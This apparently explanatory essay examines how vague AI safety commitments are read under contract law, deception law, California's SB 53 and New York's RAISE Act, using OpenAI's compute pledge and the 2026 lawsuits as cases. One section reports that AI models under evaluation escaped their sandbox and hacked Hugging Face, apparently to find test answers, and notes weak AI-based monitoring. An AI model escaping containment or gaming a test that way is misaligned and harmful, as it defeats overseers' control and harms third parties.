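# How to Interpret Vague AI Safety Commitments: Lessons from Contract Law, Treaty Law and Forecasting

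## What AI companies have promised, and how the wording leaves room for doubt

An AI safety commitment is an AI company's public statement that it will or will not do something for safety, whether or not the statement is legally binding. Since 2023, the leading developers have made many such commitments, including promises to test models for dangerous abilities, publish the results, protect their models from theft and, in the extreme case, hold a model back. Governments brokered some of these commitments, and companies wrote others on their own. When critics accuse a company of breaking a commitment, the two sides often agree on what the company did but disagree on what it had promised.

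### The main texts

In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) accepted eight pledges at the invitation of the Biden administration. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists them. The companies promised "internal and external red-teaming", in which testers deliberately attack a model to find out what harm it can do. They also promised to keep unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, in an "appropriately secure environment", and to publish a report on each significant new model covering its capabilities, limits and safety tests. Companies usually meet the reporting pledge with a system card, a document released with the model that describes its test results and safeguards. Eight more companies signed in September 2023, and Apple followed in July 2024.

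At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The policy archive AGORA keeps a full copy, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, setting thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if no safeguard could keep its risks below those thresholds.

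A safety framework is a company's published document on which AI capabilities it treats as dangerous, how it tests for them and what safeguards follow. Twelve companies had one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models. Most are written as a series of conditions. For example, OpenAI's framework, in the version METR compared, sets a "High" threshold for biology. A model crosses it if it gives people with only basic training meaningful help in making a known biological threat. OpenAI then promises not to deploy the model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish such a framework and follow it.

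The newest multi-company text is the Paris Call of 9 November 2026, which companies and governments signed at a meeting hosted by the French president, Emmanuel Macron. According to the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), developers commit to disclose known risks and, "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", to support testing by qualified independent evaluators. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed, but Google, Meta, the United States and China did not.

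Published copies of the Paris Call differ, so anyone who wants to hold a signer to it must first decide which copy to use. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies. The Dutch copy, from a day later, lists nine governments and nine companies, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom and omitting the Japanese company Sakana AI. The Dutch copy and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) include verification among the areas that need "tangible and immediate results", but the Canadian copy does not. The differences are small, and the Canadian page carries a notice that the statement is still being updated, but a contract lawyer would want to settle them before arguing about anything else.

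### Four sources of doubt

Some wordings are ambiguous, which means they have two or more distinct meanings. The Seoul signers promised to assess a model's risks "before deploying" it, which can mean before releasing it to customers or before putting it to use anywhere, including among the company's own engineers. Suppose a company lets its staff use a new model for two months and assesses its risks just before the public launch. It has kept the promise only if "deploying" means releasing to customers. The Paris Call avoids this ambiguity in at least one place, where developers promise mechanisms to shut a model down "including during training and internal use".

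Vagueness differs from ambiguity. A vague word, such as "adequately" in the Seoul text, has one meaning but no sharp boundary. If a model can coach a novice through making a pathogen and has no safeguards at all, nobody will call the risk adequately mitigated. If skilled testers have spent months failing to get past the safeguards, most people will. It is unclear whether the word covers safeguards that stop nearly every attacker but fail against an expert after three days of work. Choosing a dictionary sense removes an ambiguity, but it doesn't settle this case. Vague words are common in the field. "As appropriate" occurs four times in the short Seoul text, and in the frameworks that METR compared, Amazon promises "appropriate safeguards" and Anthropic aims to bring risk to "acceptable levels".

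Companies can have a legitimate reason for writing this way. Nobody in 2024 knew how to measure many of these risks, and a fixed figure might have been obsolete within a year. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments wrote that their approaches "may evolve" with the science, and promised to explain any change publicly. Microsoft defends qualitative thresholds in its framework by arguing that they leave flexibility while understanding of the risks is still at an early stage. But a company that intends to do very little can use the same flexibility.

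Sometimes the text lacks a term that a reader would need. In the seventh White House pledge, companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams". The clause doesn't specify a date, a measure, a budget or a headcount, or who should confirm that the companies acted. The pledge to report on new models has no deadline either, so a report that appears three months after the launch is not clearly a breach. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, pointed to a more serious gap. The companies promised to red-team their models but did not say how the results would affect the decision to release. Under the literal wording, a company could run the tests, find the model dangerous, publish the finding and release the model anyway without breaking that pledge. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*,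 concluded that the pledges as written give no criteria that would settle whether a company has done enough.

A commitment can also leave out who judges whether its conditions are met. Under the fourth Seoul commitment, companies continue developing and deploying a model "only if they assess" that the remaining risk stays below the threshold, which makes the company the judge. In the next sentence, they commit not to develop or deploy the model at all if safeguards "cannot be applied" to keep the risk down, but the text doesn't specify who decides that. A company that honestly but wrongly believes its safeguards are good enough has kept the first promise. Whether it has kept the second depends on whose assessment counts. xAI's framework leaves room for doubt in a different way, by describing thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize", so no outsider could show a breach if the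 company didn't use them.

Scope clauses create doubt about whether a promise applies at all. Where the July 2023 pledges mention particular models, they cover only those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", which included GPT-4, Claude 2 and PaLM 2. A company that trailed its rivals could therefore release its best model ever without having to red-team it under the pledge. The version for the September signers, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), instead covers models more powerful than the company's own most advanced model, so it would apply to that release. Two companies reported to have signed "the White House commitments" may therefore have promised different things for equally powerful models.

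The July clause is also ambiguous. "Current" may mean current in July 2023 or current on the day each new model comes out. The list of named models favours the fixed date, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies*, a law firm's note, likewise measures new models against those already on the market at the time. But the companies intended the pledges to last until regulation replaced them, and a standing promise about "the current frontier" is naturally read as moving with that frontier. The pledges cover nearly every major model of 2026 if the frontier is fixed at GPT-4, but only the few that set a new record if it moves.

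### Interpretation and construction

Lawyers distinguish between interpretation, which is finding out what the words of such texts mean, and construction, which is deciding what effect the words should have where their meaning doesn't settle the question. Not every lawyer thinks the line between the two is clean, and judges often do both at once, but the distinction is useful here because the sources of doubt need to be handled differently.

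In a general passage of the Paris Call, all the signers commit without qualification to safety standards backed by "credible, competent and independent third-party evaluation". The developers' own clause adds "where appropriate" and, later in the same sentence, "as appropriate", which leaves doubt about whether developers owe outside testing. A familiar rule of interpretation lets a specific clause govern a general one, so a fair reading is that developers owe support for outside testing only where it is appropriate.

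Suppose a signer releases a powerful model with no outside testing and explains that such testing was not appropriate because its own staff had already done the necessary work. The meaning of the clause is no longer in dispute, but deciding whether the company kept its commitment requires a further rule. One possible rule counts doubt against the company, because it signed the text and could have asked for clearer wording. Another accepts the company's judgement as long as it is reasonable. These are rules of construction, and people who agree on what every word in the clause means can still disagree about which rule to apply.

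Interpretation can usually resolve ambiguity, but vagueness and missing terms usually leave some questions for construction, and AI safety commitments leave many.

### A promise with a number in it

It is tempting to think that numbers would solve all this. The best-known numerical commitment in the field suggests otherwise.

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a team, led by Jan Leike and OpenAI cofounder Ilya Sutskever, to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, a problem it called superintelligence alignment. In the first paragraph of *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Compute is computing power, in practice time on specialised chips. Further down, the company said the 20% would go "over the next four years" to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment".

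The first difficulty is determining the total to which the 20 per cent applies. "Secured to date" fairly clearly means the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 and excludes whatever it secured later. The South China Morning Post soon dropped "to date", describing the pledge as 20 per cent of the compute the company "has secured over the next four years". "Secured" is also unclear, since it might cover only chips already running, or also chips on order and capacity under contract. The announcement gave no figure for any of these.

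The promised rate of use is just as unclear. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that, according to one person familiar with the team's work, the company never explained whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% a year for three years with the bulk in the fourth. The difference between these schedules is easy to underestimate. In a hypothetical example, a company has 100 units of computing power when it makes the promise, and its capacity doubles every year.

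| Reading of "20%" | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the original 100 units, every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| 5% of the original 100 units, every year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| 1% for three years, the rest in year 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 | 20 |
| 20% of all capacity, including new chips | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 300 |

The largest total is fifteen times the smallest. Interpretation rules out the total of 300, because that reading would require deleting "to date", but it doesn't settle which of the other totals is correct.

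It is also unclear who was to receive the compute. "This effort" appears in a sentence about starting a new team, so it seems to mean the team. In the later passage, OpenAI instead tied the compute to the problem and said it expected "many teams to contribute".

By May 2024 Sutskever and Leike had resigned and OpenAI had disbanded the team. About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it never received close to 20%, and that OpenAI's leadership repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. They spoke anonymously and OpenAI did not respond to requests for comment, but Leike had already written publicly that his team was at times "struggling for compute". Tech Brew, summarising an investigation by the *New Yorker* in April 2026, put the team's share of compute at around 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware.

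OpenAI did not concede a breach. In the summer of 2024, five US senators asked the company, in a letter published by the Office of Senator Brian Schatz, what steps it was taking to dedicate 20% of its computing resources to safety research, or else what the true percentage was. OpenAI replied that it would continue to uphold the promise, which BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported as covering "safety-related research over multiple years", although the original period was four years. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote in a post reproduced by NDTV that the 20% was for "safety efforts across the entire company". That is wider than either version in the original announcement. In 2023, OpenAI had said the compute was for superintelligence alignment, and had described the new team's work as additional to its existing work on the safety of products like ChatGPT.

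Whether OpenAI broke its promise depends on how the promise is read. If it promised the Superalignment team 20% of its compute each year, it had broken the promise by May 2024. If it promised 20% of its 2023 compute total for superintelligence alignment work by any team, with no schedule for using it, it has until July 2027 to deliver. The first reading fits the announcement's opening paragraph and what members of the team seem to have expected, while the second fits the more detailed sentence further down. OpenAI chose the reading that suited it, its critics chose another, and neither side had any authority over the other. This leaves open what rule should be used to interpret such promises and who should apply it.

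## The view that the promises bind no one, and the laws that can enforce them

Voluntary AI safety pledges mostly bind no one under contract law, but the argument that they have no legal force is much weaker once consumer protection law, negotiated agreements and the new state AI statutes are considered. If the pledges did bind no one, the dispute over what OpenAI's 20% promise means would make no legal difference, and a company could stretch or drop a safety commitment and risk only its reputation.

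### Why a pledge is probably not a contract

The wording of the main texts supports the sceptics. The White House and Seoul commitments are both labelled "voluntary", and neither provides for a penalty or names a court. California's legislature took the same view when it passed SB 53. It wrote in its findings (reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025)) that the major developers had "voluntarily established" safety frameworks, and that public reporting had to become mandatory because some of them reported too little. If the companies had already owed the public these frameworks and reports, much of the statute would have been unnecessary.

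There is also a policy argument against enforcing the pledges. A company that expects a lawsuit over every pledge will make fewer of them, or will have its lawyers remove the substance first. In 2023 the United States had no AI safety statute to rely on instead, and the White House got promises of testing and disclosure quickly, probably in part because the companies gave up so little by signing.

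Contract doctrine supports the same conclusion. The usual reference is the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a summary of American contract law that courts often follow. One of the firmer White House pledges, to publish a report on each significant new model, is a fair test case.

This pledge may lack consideration, which is an act or return promise that the promisor bargains for and gets in exchange for a promise. The White House gave the companies publicity and perhaps some goodwill, but it promised them nothing. The companies may well have hoped to head off stricter rules, but the White House never agreed to that, and three months later President Biden signed an executive order that imposed reporting duties on developers.

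A promise can also fail because it is illusory, meaning that its words leave the promisor free to do nothing. Under section 77 of the Restatement, a promise isn't consideration if it lets the promisor choose between alternatives and one of them would not have been consideration on its own. So a company's promise to act only if it wants to isn't consideration, even when it is part of a real exchange. The reporting pledge is not illusory, since a company that publishes nothing about a significant model has broken it. xAI's list of procedures that it "may utilize" would be illusory. The Seoul promise to continue "only if they assess" the risk to be below a threshold is a closer case. Courts usually uphold promises of this kind by requiring the promisor to exercise its judgement honestly, so a signer would at least have to make a genuine assessment.

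Indefiniteness is the objection that best fits the complaints about vague wording. Section 33 requires terms to be "reasonably certain", meaning that they give a court a basis for deciding whether a breach occurred and what remedy to order. This standard is easier to meet than many critics of the pledges assume. Courts routinely fill a missing deadline with a reasonable time, so the lack of a due date for the report wouldn't make that promise unenforceable. The promise to "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams" probably would fail, because a judge couldn't tell whether a company had broken it or just had less money to spend that year.

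Even if the reporting pledge formed a contract between a company and the government, a citizen could sue to enforce it only as an intended beneficiary, someone whom the parties meant to benefit and to let enforce the promise. People who merely stand to gain have no such right. In *Martinez v. Socoma* (1974), companies had taken federal money and promised jobs to unemployed residents of East Los Angeles, then provided far fewer than promised. The California Supreme Court held that the residents could not sue, even though they were a defined group with a concrete loss. The public at large, the only apparent beneficiary of an AI pledge, would have a weaker claim than they did.

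The reporting pledge therefore fails as a contract because nobody bargained for it and nobody in particular can claim it, although its wording would have been good enough. More precise terms would make breaches of the pledges easier to spot, but would not by themselves turn the pledges into contracts.

Contract law has an exception for people who rely on a promise. Under section 90 of the Restatement, a court can enforce a promise without consideration if the promisor should have expected someone to act on it, someone did, and injustice would otherwise follow. A researcher who turned down another job in 2023 to join OpenAI's Superalignment team because of the 20% compute pledge would have a better claim than any member of the public. But California courts require a clear and unambiguous promise before they apply the exception, so the ambiguity of the announcement could decide the case. OpenAI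 would argue that the wording supports several schedules and doesn't reserve the compute for one team.

### When a promise is also a sales claim

Deception law can apply to a promise even if it was not part of a bargain. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive practices in commerce, and the Commission has long applied it to companies' voluntary assurances. In 1998 it charged GeoCities, an early web-hosting company, with misrepresenting what it did with its users' personal information. In 2014 Snapchat settled charges that it had misled users by saying their messages would disappear when recipients could save them. No general federal law required either company to make these privacy promises, but once they had made them, they could not mislead people about them. But only the Commission can enforce section 5. If it has other priorities and does not act on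 a broken promise, private individuals cannot sue under the section themselves.

California's Unfair Competition Law has more potential plaintiffs. It covers any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business act or practice". The remedies are an injunction and a penalty of up to $2,500 per violation, according to a table published by the California Attorney General. Public prosecutors can sue without showing that anyone lost money. Private plaintiffs can also ask for an injunction, but since 2004 they have had to show that they lost money or property themselves.

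The penalty for each violation is small, but the total can be large because a court may count every misleading communication as a separate violation. In 2022 a California appeal court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 per communication. Penalties could add up in the same way for a safety assurance that a company repeats to thousands of customers.

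Deception law punishes misleading statements, though, and a promise about the future is not misleading merely because the company later breaks it. If OpenAI meant to deliver the 20% in July 2023 and had the means, changing its mind in 2024 would not make the original statement deceptive. A statement about present practice, such as "We monitor our models during testing", is much more open to legal challenge because it is true or false on the day the company publishes it. System cards and frameworks contain many such statements, so they may carry more legal risk than the grander pledges that attract public attention.

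State prosecutors have begun to take this route. In June 2026 the Florida Attorney General sued OpenAI and Sam Altman, alleging among other things that they had falsely assured users that ChatGPT was safe. Courts applying such laws interpret a disputed claim as a reasonable consumer would.

### Promises that bought something

OpenAI made its most clearly binding safety promises in 2025, in return for being allowed to reorganise its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. A nonprofit had controlled OpenAI since its early years, and state attorneys general supervise charities, so OpenAI needed the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it is based, not to object. In October 2025 they agreed not to, on conditions.

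Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), citing Politico, describes the California document as a binding agreement that required security commitments, including an internal committee to review each model's safety and security. Under the terms OpenAI and the two states announced, this committee can order the company to hold back a model even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow its release.

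The agreement has everything the White House pledges lacked. Each side gave something to get what it wanted from the other, and a named public official has standing to complain of a breach. A voluntary framework could contain almost the same sentence about reviewing models for safety, but an attorney general could hold OpenAI to it as a promise only if it were in an agreement like this one. The public still can't enforce the agreement directly, and an attorney general who has approved a restructuring may be reluctant to reopen it. Nevertheless, Rob Bonta, who signed for California, was suing OpenAI about a year later.

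### SB 53 and the duty to follow one's own framework

A statute can make a promise binding without any exchange. SB 53 does so for a "large frontier developer", a company with annual revenue above $500 million that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Such a company must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten topics, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, the security of model weights and the risks of internal use.

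The requirement that large developers comply with their own frameworks is the largest change in the legal status of safety commitments since the pledges of 2023. Before 2026, a framework was a company policy, and a company that ignored it faced only some bad press. Now a large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the Attorney General can sue for it.

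SB 53 also resolves one ambiguity in the Seoul text by defining "deploy" as making a model available to a third party. Use by a company's own engineers is therefore not deployment. The framework must still cover that use, because the law separately requires a review of safeguards before a company uses a model "extensively internally".

A separate provision forbids a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from a company's models or about how the company manages that risk. For large developers, the ban also covers such statements about whether they follow their frameworks. It applies to informal statements as well as formal documents, so a blog post or an interview could breach it. A statement is exempt if it was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". Both conditions must hold, so a sincere but careless claim isn't exempt.

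This exception applies only to statements. Suppose a company announces, with good reason to believe it, that it completed every test its framework requires, but a contractor had skipped one. The exception covers the announcement, but the missed test may still breach the framework, and SB 53 has no equivalent defence for that. Good faith would presumably reduce the penalty, which depends on severity, but it wouldn't excuse the violation.

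The law has several weaknesses. According to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill, late amendments added the good-faith exception and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. For the smallest company that counts as large, that is 0.2% of a year's revenue. Each company also writes its own framework, so it chooses what the framework commits it to. The law therefore gives a developer's lawyer a reason to replace "we will test every model for two weeks" with "we will test models as appropriate", because a breach of the precise version is easier to prove.

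Companies can also weaken a framework openly. SB 53 lets a developer make a material change as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The text does not make clear which version governs a model released during those 30 days, before the public has seen the change. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* cites an assessment by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety. The assessment found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain danger points. SB 53 would not have stopped them, although it would have required them to publicly explain any material change to a framework.

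The first public accusation under the framework duty came within weeks, in February 2026, when a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI replied that it had complied, and that the disputed passage in its safety report was meant to clarify ambiguous language in its framework, as Fortune (2026) reported. An argument about ambiguous language in an OpenAI promise, which had no legal consequence in 2024, could now lead to a financial penalty if the Attorney General chose to bring a case.

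### New York's version

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally a different kind of law from California's SB 53, but is now close to it. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, she complained in a memorandum that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that she had by then agreed with the legislature on amendments to bring the act into line with SB 53, which she signed on 27 March 2026. The table compares SB 53 as enacted with the amended text in the New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

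| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Framework | Must describe how the company "approaches" ten topics | Must describe "in detail" how the company "handles" the same ten topics |
| False or misleading statements | Ban, with an exception for reasonable statements in good faith | Same ban and exception |
| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days | Report within 72 hours |
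| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Who can seek the penalty | Attorney General | Attorney General |
| Power to make further rules | Narrow, mainly to accept equivalent federal incident rules | Broad, for a new office in the Department of Financial Services |

Two of these differences matter for vague commitments. The words "in detail" give New York's Attorney General an argument that a framework full of "as appropriate" is itself a violation, even if the company does everything in it. The new office can also issue regulations, including further reporting requirements, so it could settle some questions before a dispute arises. In California, the courts will have to settle most of them. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final act omits third-party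 audits and, unlike SB 53, protection for whistleblowers.

The two laws may also differ on private lawsuits. The RAISE Act states that it creates no private right to sue over violations. SB 53 reserves only the civil penalty to the Attorney General and leaves rights and remedies under other laws intact. The "unlawful" branch of the Unfair Competition Law lets plaintiffs sue over breaches of other statutes, so a private plaintiff who had lost money could try to seek an injunction over a developer's failure to follow its framework. The developer would answer that the legislature meant only the Attorney General to enforce SB 53. The wording favors the plaintiff, though a court could disagree.

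### The two lawsuits of November 2026

An incident in July 2026 tested these laws. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally stop them from hacking and confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. OpenAI says the models found a previously unknown flaw in a service that fetched software, reached the open internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, apparently to look for the test answers. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack days before OpenAI traced it to its own testing.

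As KQED explained, OpenAI had no duty under SB 53 to report this. A critical safety incident generally requires death, bodily injury or catastrophic harm. The one category that requires no harm covers a model deceiving its developer, but it excludes evaluations designed to elicit that behaviour. The RAISE Act uses the same definition. In August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. A developer can still face the penalty for non-compliance if its framework promises to contain its models during tests and it fails to do so, whether or not the incident was reportable.

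On 16 November 2026 California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and Civil Code section 3494, which concerns public nuisance, a condition that harms or endangers the community. The nuisance claim doesn't depend on OpenAI having made any commitment or other statement about safety.

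The charge of misleading the public does depend on what OpenAI told people. Bonta relies on OpenAI's assurances that it ran its experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight, monitored its models robustly, and had sandboxes secure enough to hold them. He alleges that these statements were misleading, that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, and that it admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI didn't owe the public compliance with policies it had never published, but evidence that it broke them would make its public statements harder to defend.

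These assurances are claims about present practice, which suits deception law. They are vague, but the facts may be far enough from the borderline that the vagueness doesn't matter. "Appropriate safeguards" could describe many arrangements, but "constant oversight" is harder to reconcile with an attack that lasted about two and a half days and that OpenAI says it learned about from the victim. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that evaluators such as METR have told Congress that many developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models under test. OpenAI could therefore argue that "oversight" includes monitoring by AI systems, even if they miss things, and that it had oversight, though of a poor kind. A court would have to decide whether the public understood the word that way.

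OpenAI made a different argument in its immediate reply. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major lab has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). That may help against the charge of unusual recklessness, but it does little against the charge of misleading people, because an assurance doesn't become true when competitors have the same fault.

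Four days earlier, four nonprofits had brought a much broader case in the same court against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). The complaint's caption cites only the Unfair Competition Law (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*). According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the practices the plaintiffs call unlawful include pursuing superintelligence and AI that improves itself. As of 13 November, no court had ruled on the claims and no defendant had filed a response.

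Unlike Bonta, who opens his case with the companies' reassurances, the nonprofits open with their warnings. They quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, putting the chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25%, and Altman calling superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. The nonprofits use these statements as admissions that the companies know the danger. This largely avoids the problem of interpreting pledges, since the plaintiffs needn't show what anyone promised. But they must persuade a judge that building the technology is itself unlawful or unfair, which is a far larger step than finding that a company misdescribed its monitoring. They must also show that they lost money or property. California's Supreme Court made that easier in 2023, when it held that an organisation can meet the requirement by diverting resources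 to counter a threat to its mission.

### One sentence under three kinds of law

The claim that safety promises bind no one is therefore true of a bare pledge in contract law, but not in general. It also leaves out how a promise's legal status affects its meaning. One example is the promise "We will not release a model until its safeguards are adequate."

If a hospital group's contract with an AI company includes the sentence, a court will look for what the two parties meant by it and may resolve any remaining doubt against the side that drafted it. If the company puts the sentence on its website to win customers, its meaning under deception law depends on how a reasonable customer would understand it, and the company's private understanding counts for little.

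If a company puts the same sentence in a framework published under SB 53, it has a statutory duty to follow it. The legislature directed courts to construe the act liberally to serve its purposes, but it gave no rule for interpreting the documents that companies write under it. The Attorney General could argue that courts should resolve doubt against the company because it chose the word "adequate". The company could answer that the legislature left the content of frameworks to developers and so must have meant to accept their reasonable judgements. A developer whose safeguards stop most attackers but not a determined expert could lose under the Attorney General's approach and win under the company's.

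## Reading the words as a reasonable outsider would, with doubt held against the author

An Attorney General who wanted to hold a developer to the word "adequate" would probably start from the principle that a public promise means what a reasonable reader would take it to mean, whatever its author privately intended. If a fair reading still leaves doubt, the doubt counts against the author. This is hard on companies, but less so than their critics often assume, because most of the interpreting happens before that second rule applies.

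Under what lawyers call the objective theory of contract, a court looks at what the parties said and did, and ignores intentions they kept to themselves. The other side had only the words to go on, and a promisor who could rely on a private meaning could escape almost any promise by testifying to one later. But a promisor need not honour a meaning it had no reason to know of, according to the Restatement's comments, which Open Casebook's *Interpretation* reproduces.

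### What counts as chicken

In May 1957 a New York company agreed to sell frozen chicken in two sizes to a Swiss importer. When the first shipment arrived, the importer found that the larger birds were stewing chickens, too old for broiling or frying, and it later sued. In *Frigaliment Importing Co. v. B.N.S. Int'l Sales Corp*, Judge Friendly (1960) had to decide whether "chicken" in the contract meant a young chicken or any chicken, both of which were dictionary meanings.

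Friendly began with the text. The importer argued that the smaller birds had to be young, because old ones don't come in that size, so the larger birds had to be young too. Friendly was unpersuaded, since a seller could fill an order for apples of two sizes with two kinds of apple. The seller pointed out that the contract called for "Grade A, Government Inspected" chicken, and that the government's grading regulations listed stewing chicken as one of six classes of chicken. Friendly saw some force in using the regulations to define the contract's terms.

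The court next considered the dealings between the parties. They had cabled each other mostly in German but had used the English word "chicken". The importer said it chose the English word because it meant a young bird, while the German *Huhn* covers old ones as well. But the seller's representative testified that he had asked the importer's go-between what the importer wanted, and the go-between had answered "any kind of chickens". He said he had also asked whether the cable meant *Huhn*, and the go-between had said yes.

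The importer also claimed that poultry traders used "chicken" to mean young chicken. The seller was new to the trade, so the importer had to prove either that the seller knew of the usage or that it was too well established for the seller to have missed. The evidence was mixed. One of the importer's witnesses, a buyer for Swiss cooperatives, testified that he would understand "chicken" as a broiler, but in his own orders he wrote "broiler" when he wanted one. A processing plant operator who testified for the seller defined chicken as "everything except a goose, a duck, and a turkey".

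The price supported the seller's reading. The importer had offered 33 cents a pound for the larger birds when young ones of that size cost 35 to 37 cents, and it could hardly have expected the seller to sell at a loss deliberately. The seller also argued that the importer had let a second shipment go ahead after learning what the first contained. Friendly gave that no weight in deciding what the contract meant, because the importer had protested from the start.

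Friendly concluded that the seller honestly believed stewing chicken would satisfy the contract, but that this belief mattered only because it matched an objective meaning of the word "chicken". The importer lost because, as the party claiming a breach, it had to prove that the contract used the word in the narrow sense, and it had not. Friendly did not rule that the broad meaning was better.

The burden of proof matters a great deal for AI commitments because the accuser usually argues for the narrower, more demanding sense of the words. When the evidence is evenly balanced, a company that kept its promise in one ordinary sense wins. The objective theory alone therefore protects the public from secret meanings but not from ambiguous wording.

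Trade usage is more helpful to the accuser. A leading AI developer can't plausibly deny knowing what "red-teaming" means in its field. Members of the public are newcomers to that field, so a company that relies on an insiders' meaning to soften a promise should have to show that its readers knew of it. In one of the Restatement's examples, a seller who promises horsemeat scraps with "minimum 50% protein" can deliver 49.5% if both sides know that the trade treats the two figures as equivalent. An AI company that claimed a similar tolerance for "every model" or "20%" would need to show the same shared knowledge.

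Under the Restatement, a party's conduct after making a promise can also count against that party, as evidence that it knew how the other side understood the words, but self-serving conduct gets no weight in its favour. Altman's explanation in 2024 that OpenAI's 20% pledge covered safety work across the whole company would therefore do little to help OpenAI.

### Two ships called *Peerless*

Sometimes the outward evidence fits two meanings equally well. In *Raffles v. Wichelhaus* (Court of Exchequer, 1864), the buyers had agreed to take 125 bales of cotton "to arrive ex Peerless from Bombay". Two ships called *Peerless* sailed from Bombay, one in October and one in December. The buyers said they had meant the October ship, but the seller offered cotton from the December one.

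The seller's lawyer argued that the ship didn't matter as long as it had the right name. Chief Baron Pollock compared the contract to one for wine from a particular estate in France or Spain, where two estates share the name. The buyers' lawyer then argued that the parties had never agreed on the same thing, and so had no binding contract. The court stopped him there and ruled for the buyers without giving reasons. Lawyers usually take the case to mean that there is no contract if two parties attach different meanings to a term and neither has reason to know the other's. The cotton buyers therefore owed nothing, unlike in the chicken case, where the contract survived and the seller had performed it.

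An AI company might welcome that result. The "current industry frontier" in the July 2023 White House pledges could be fixed or moving, and if neither meaning prevailed, a company could say that it had promised nothing about later models. But section 201 of the Restatement greatly limits this defense. If one party had reason to know what the other understood, and the other had no reason to suspect a different meaning, the innocent party's meaning prevails. Neither cotton merchant appears to have known about the second ship, whereas a company that writes its own pledge can check the draft for double meanings before publishing it and has a fair idea of how reporters and customers will read it.

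Section 1649 of California's Civil Code goes further. It requires courts to read an uncertain promise the way the promisor believed, when making it, that the promisee understood it. The promisor's private thoughts therefore matter, but mainly as evidence against the promisor. If a policy employee wrote in an email before publication that "people will think this covers every model", a court applying section 1649 could hold the company to that reading even if its executives intended a narrower one. The rule assumes a contract with a promisee, so a court would have to adapt it for a framework addressed to the public.

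### What a customer takes away

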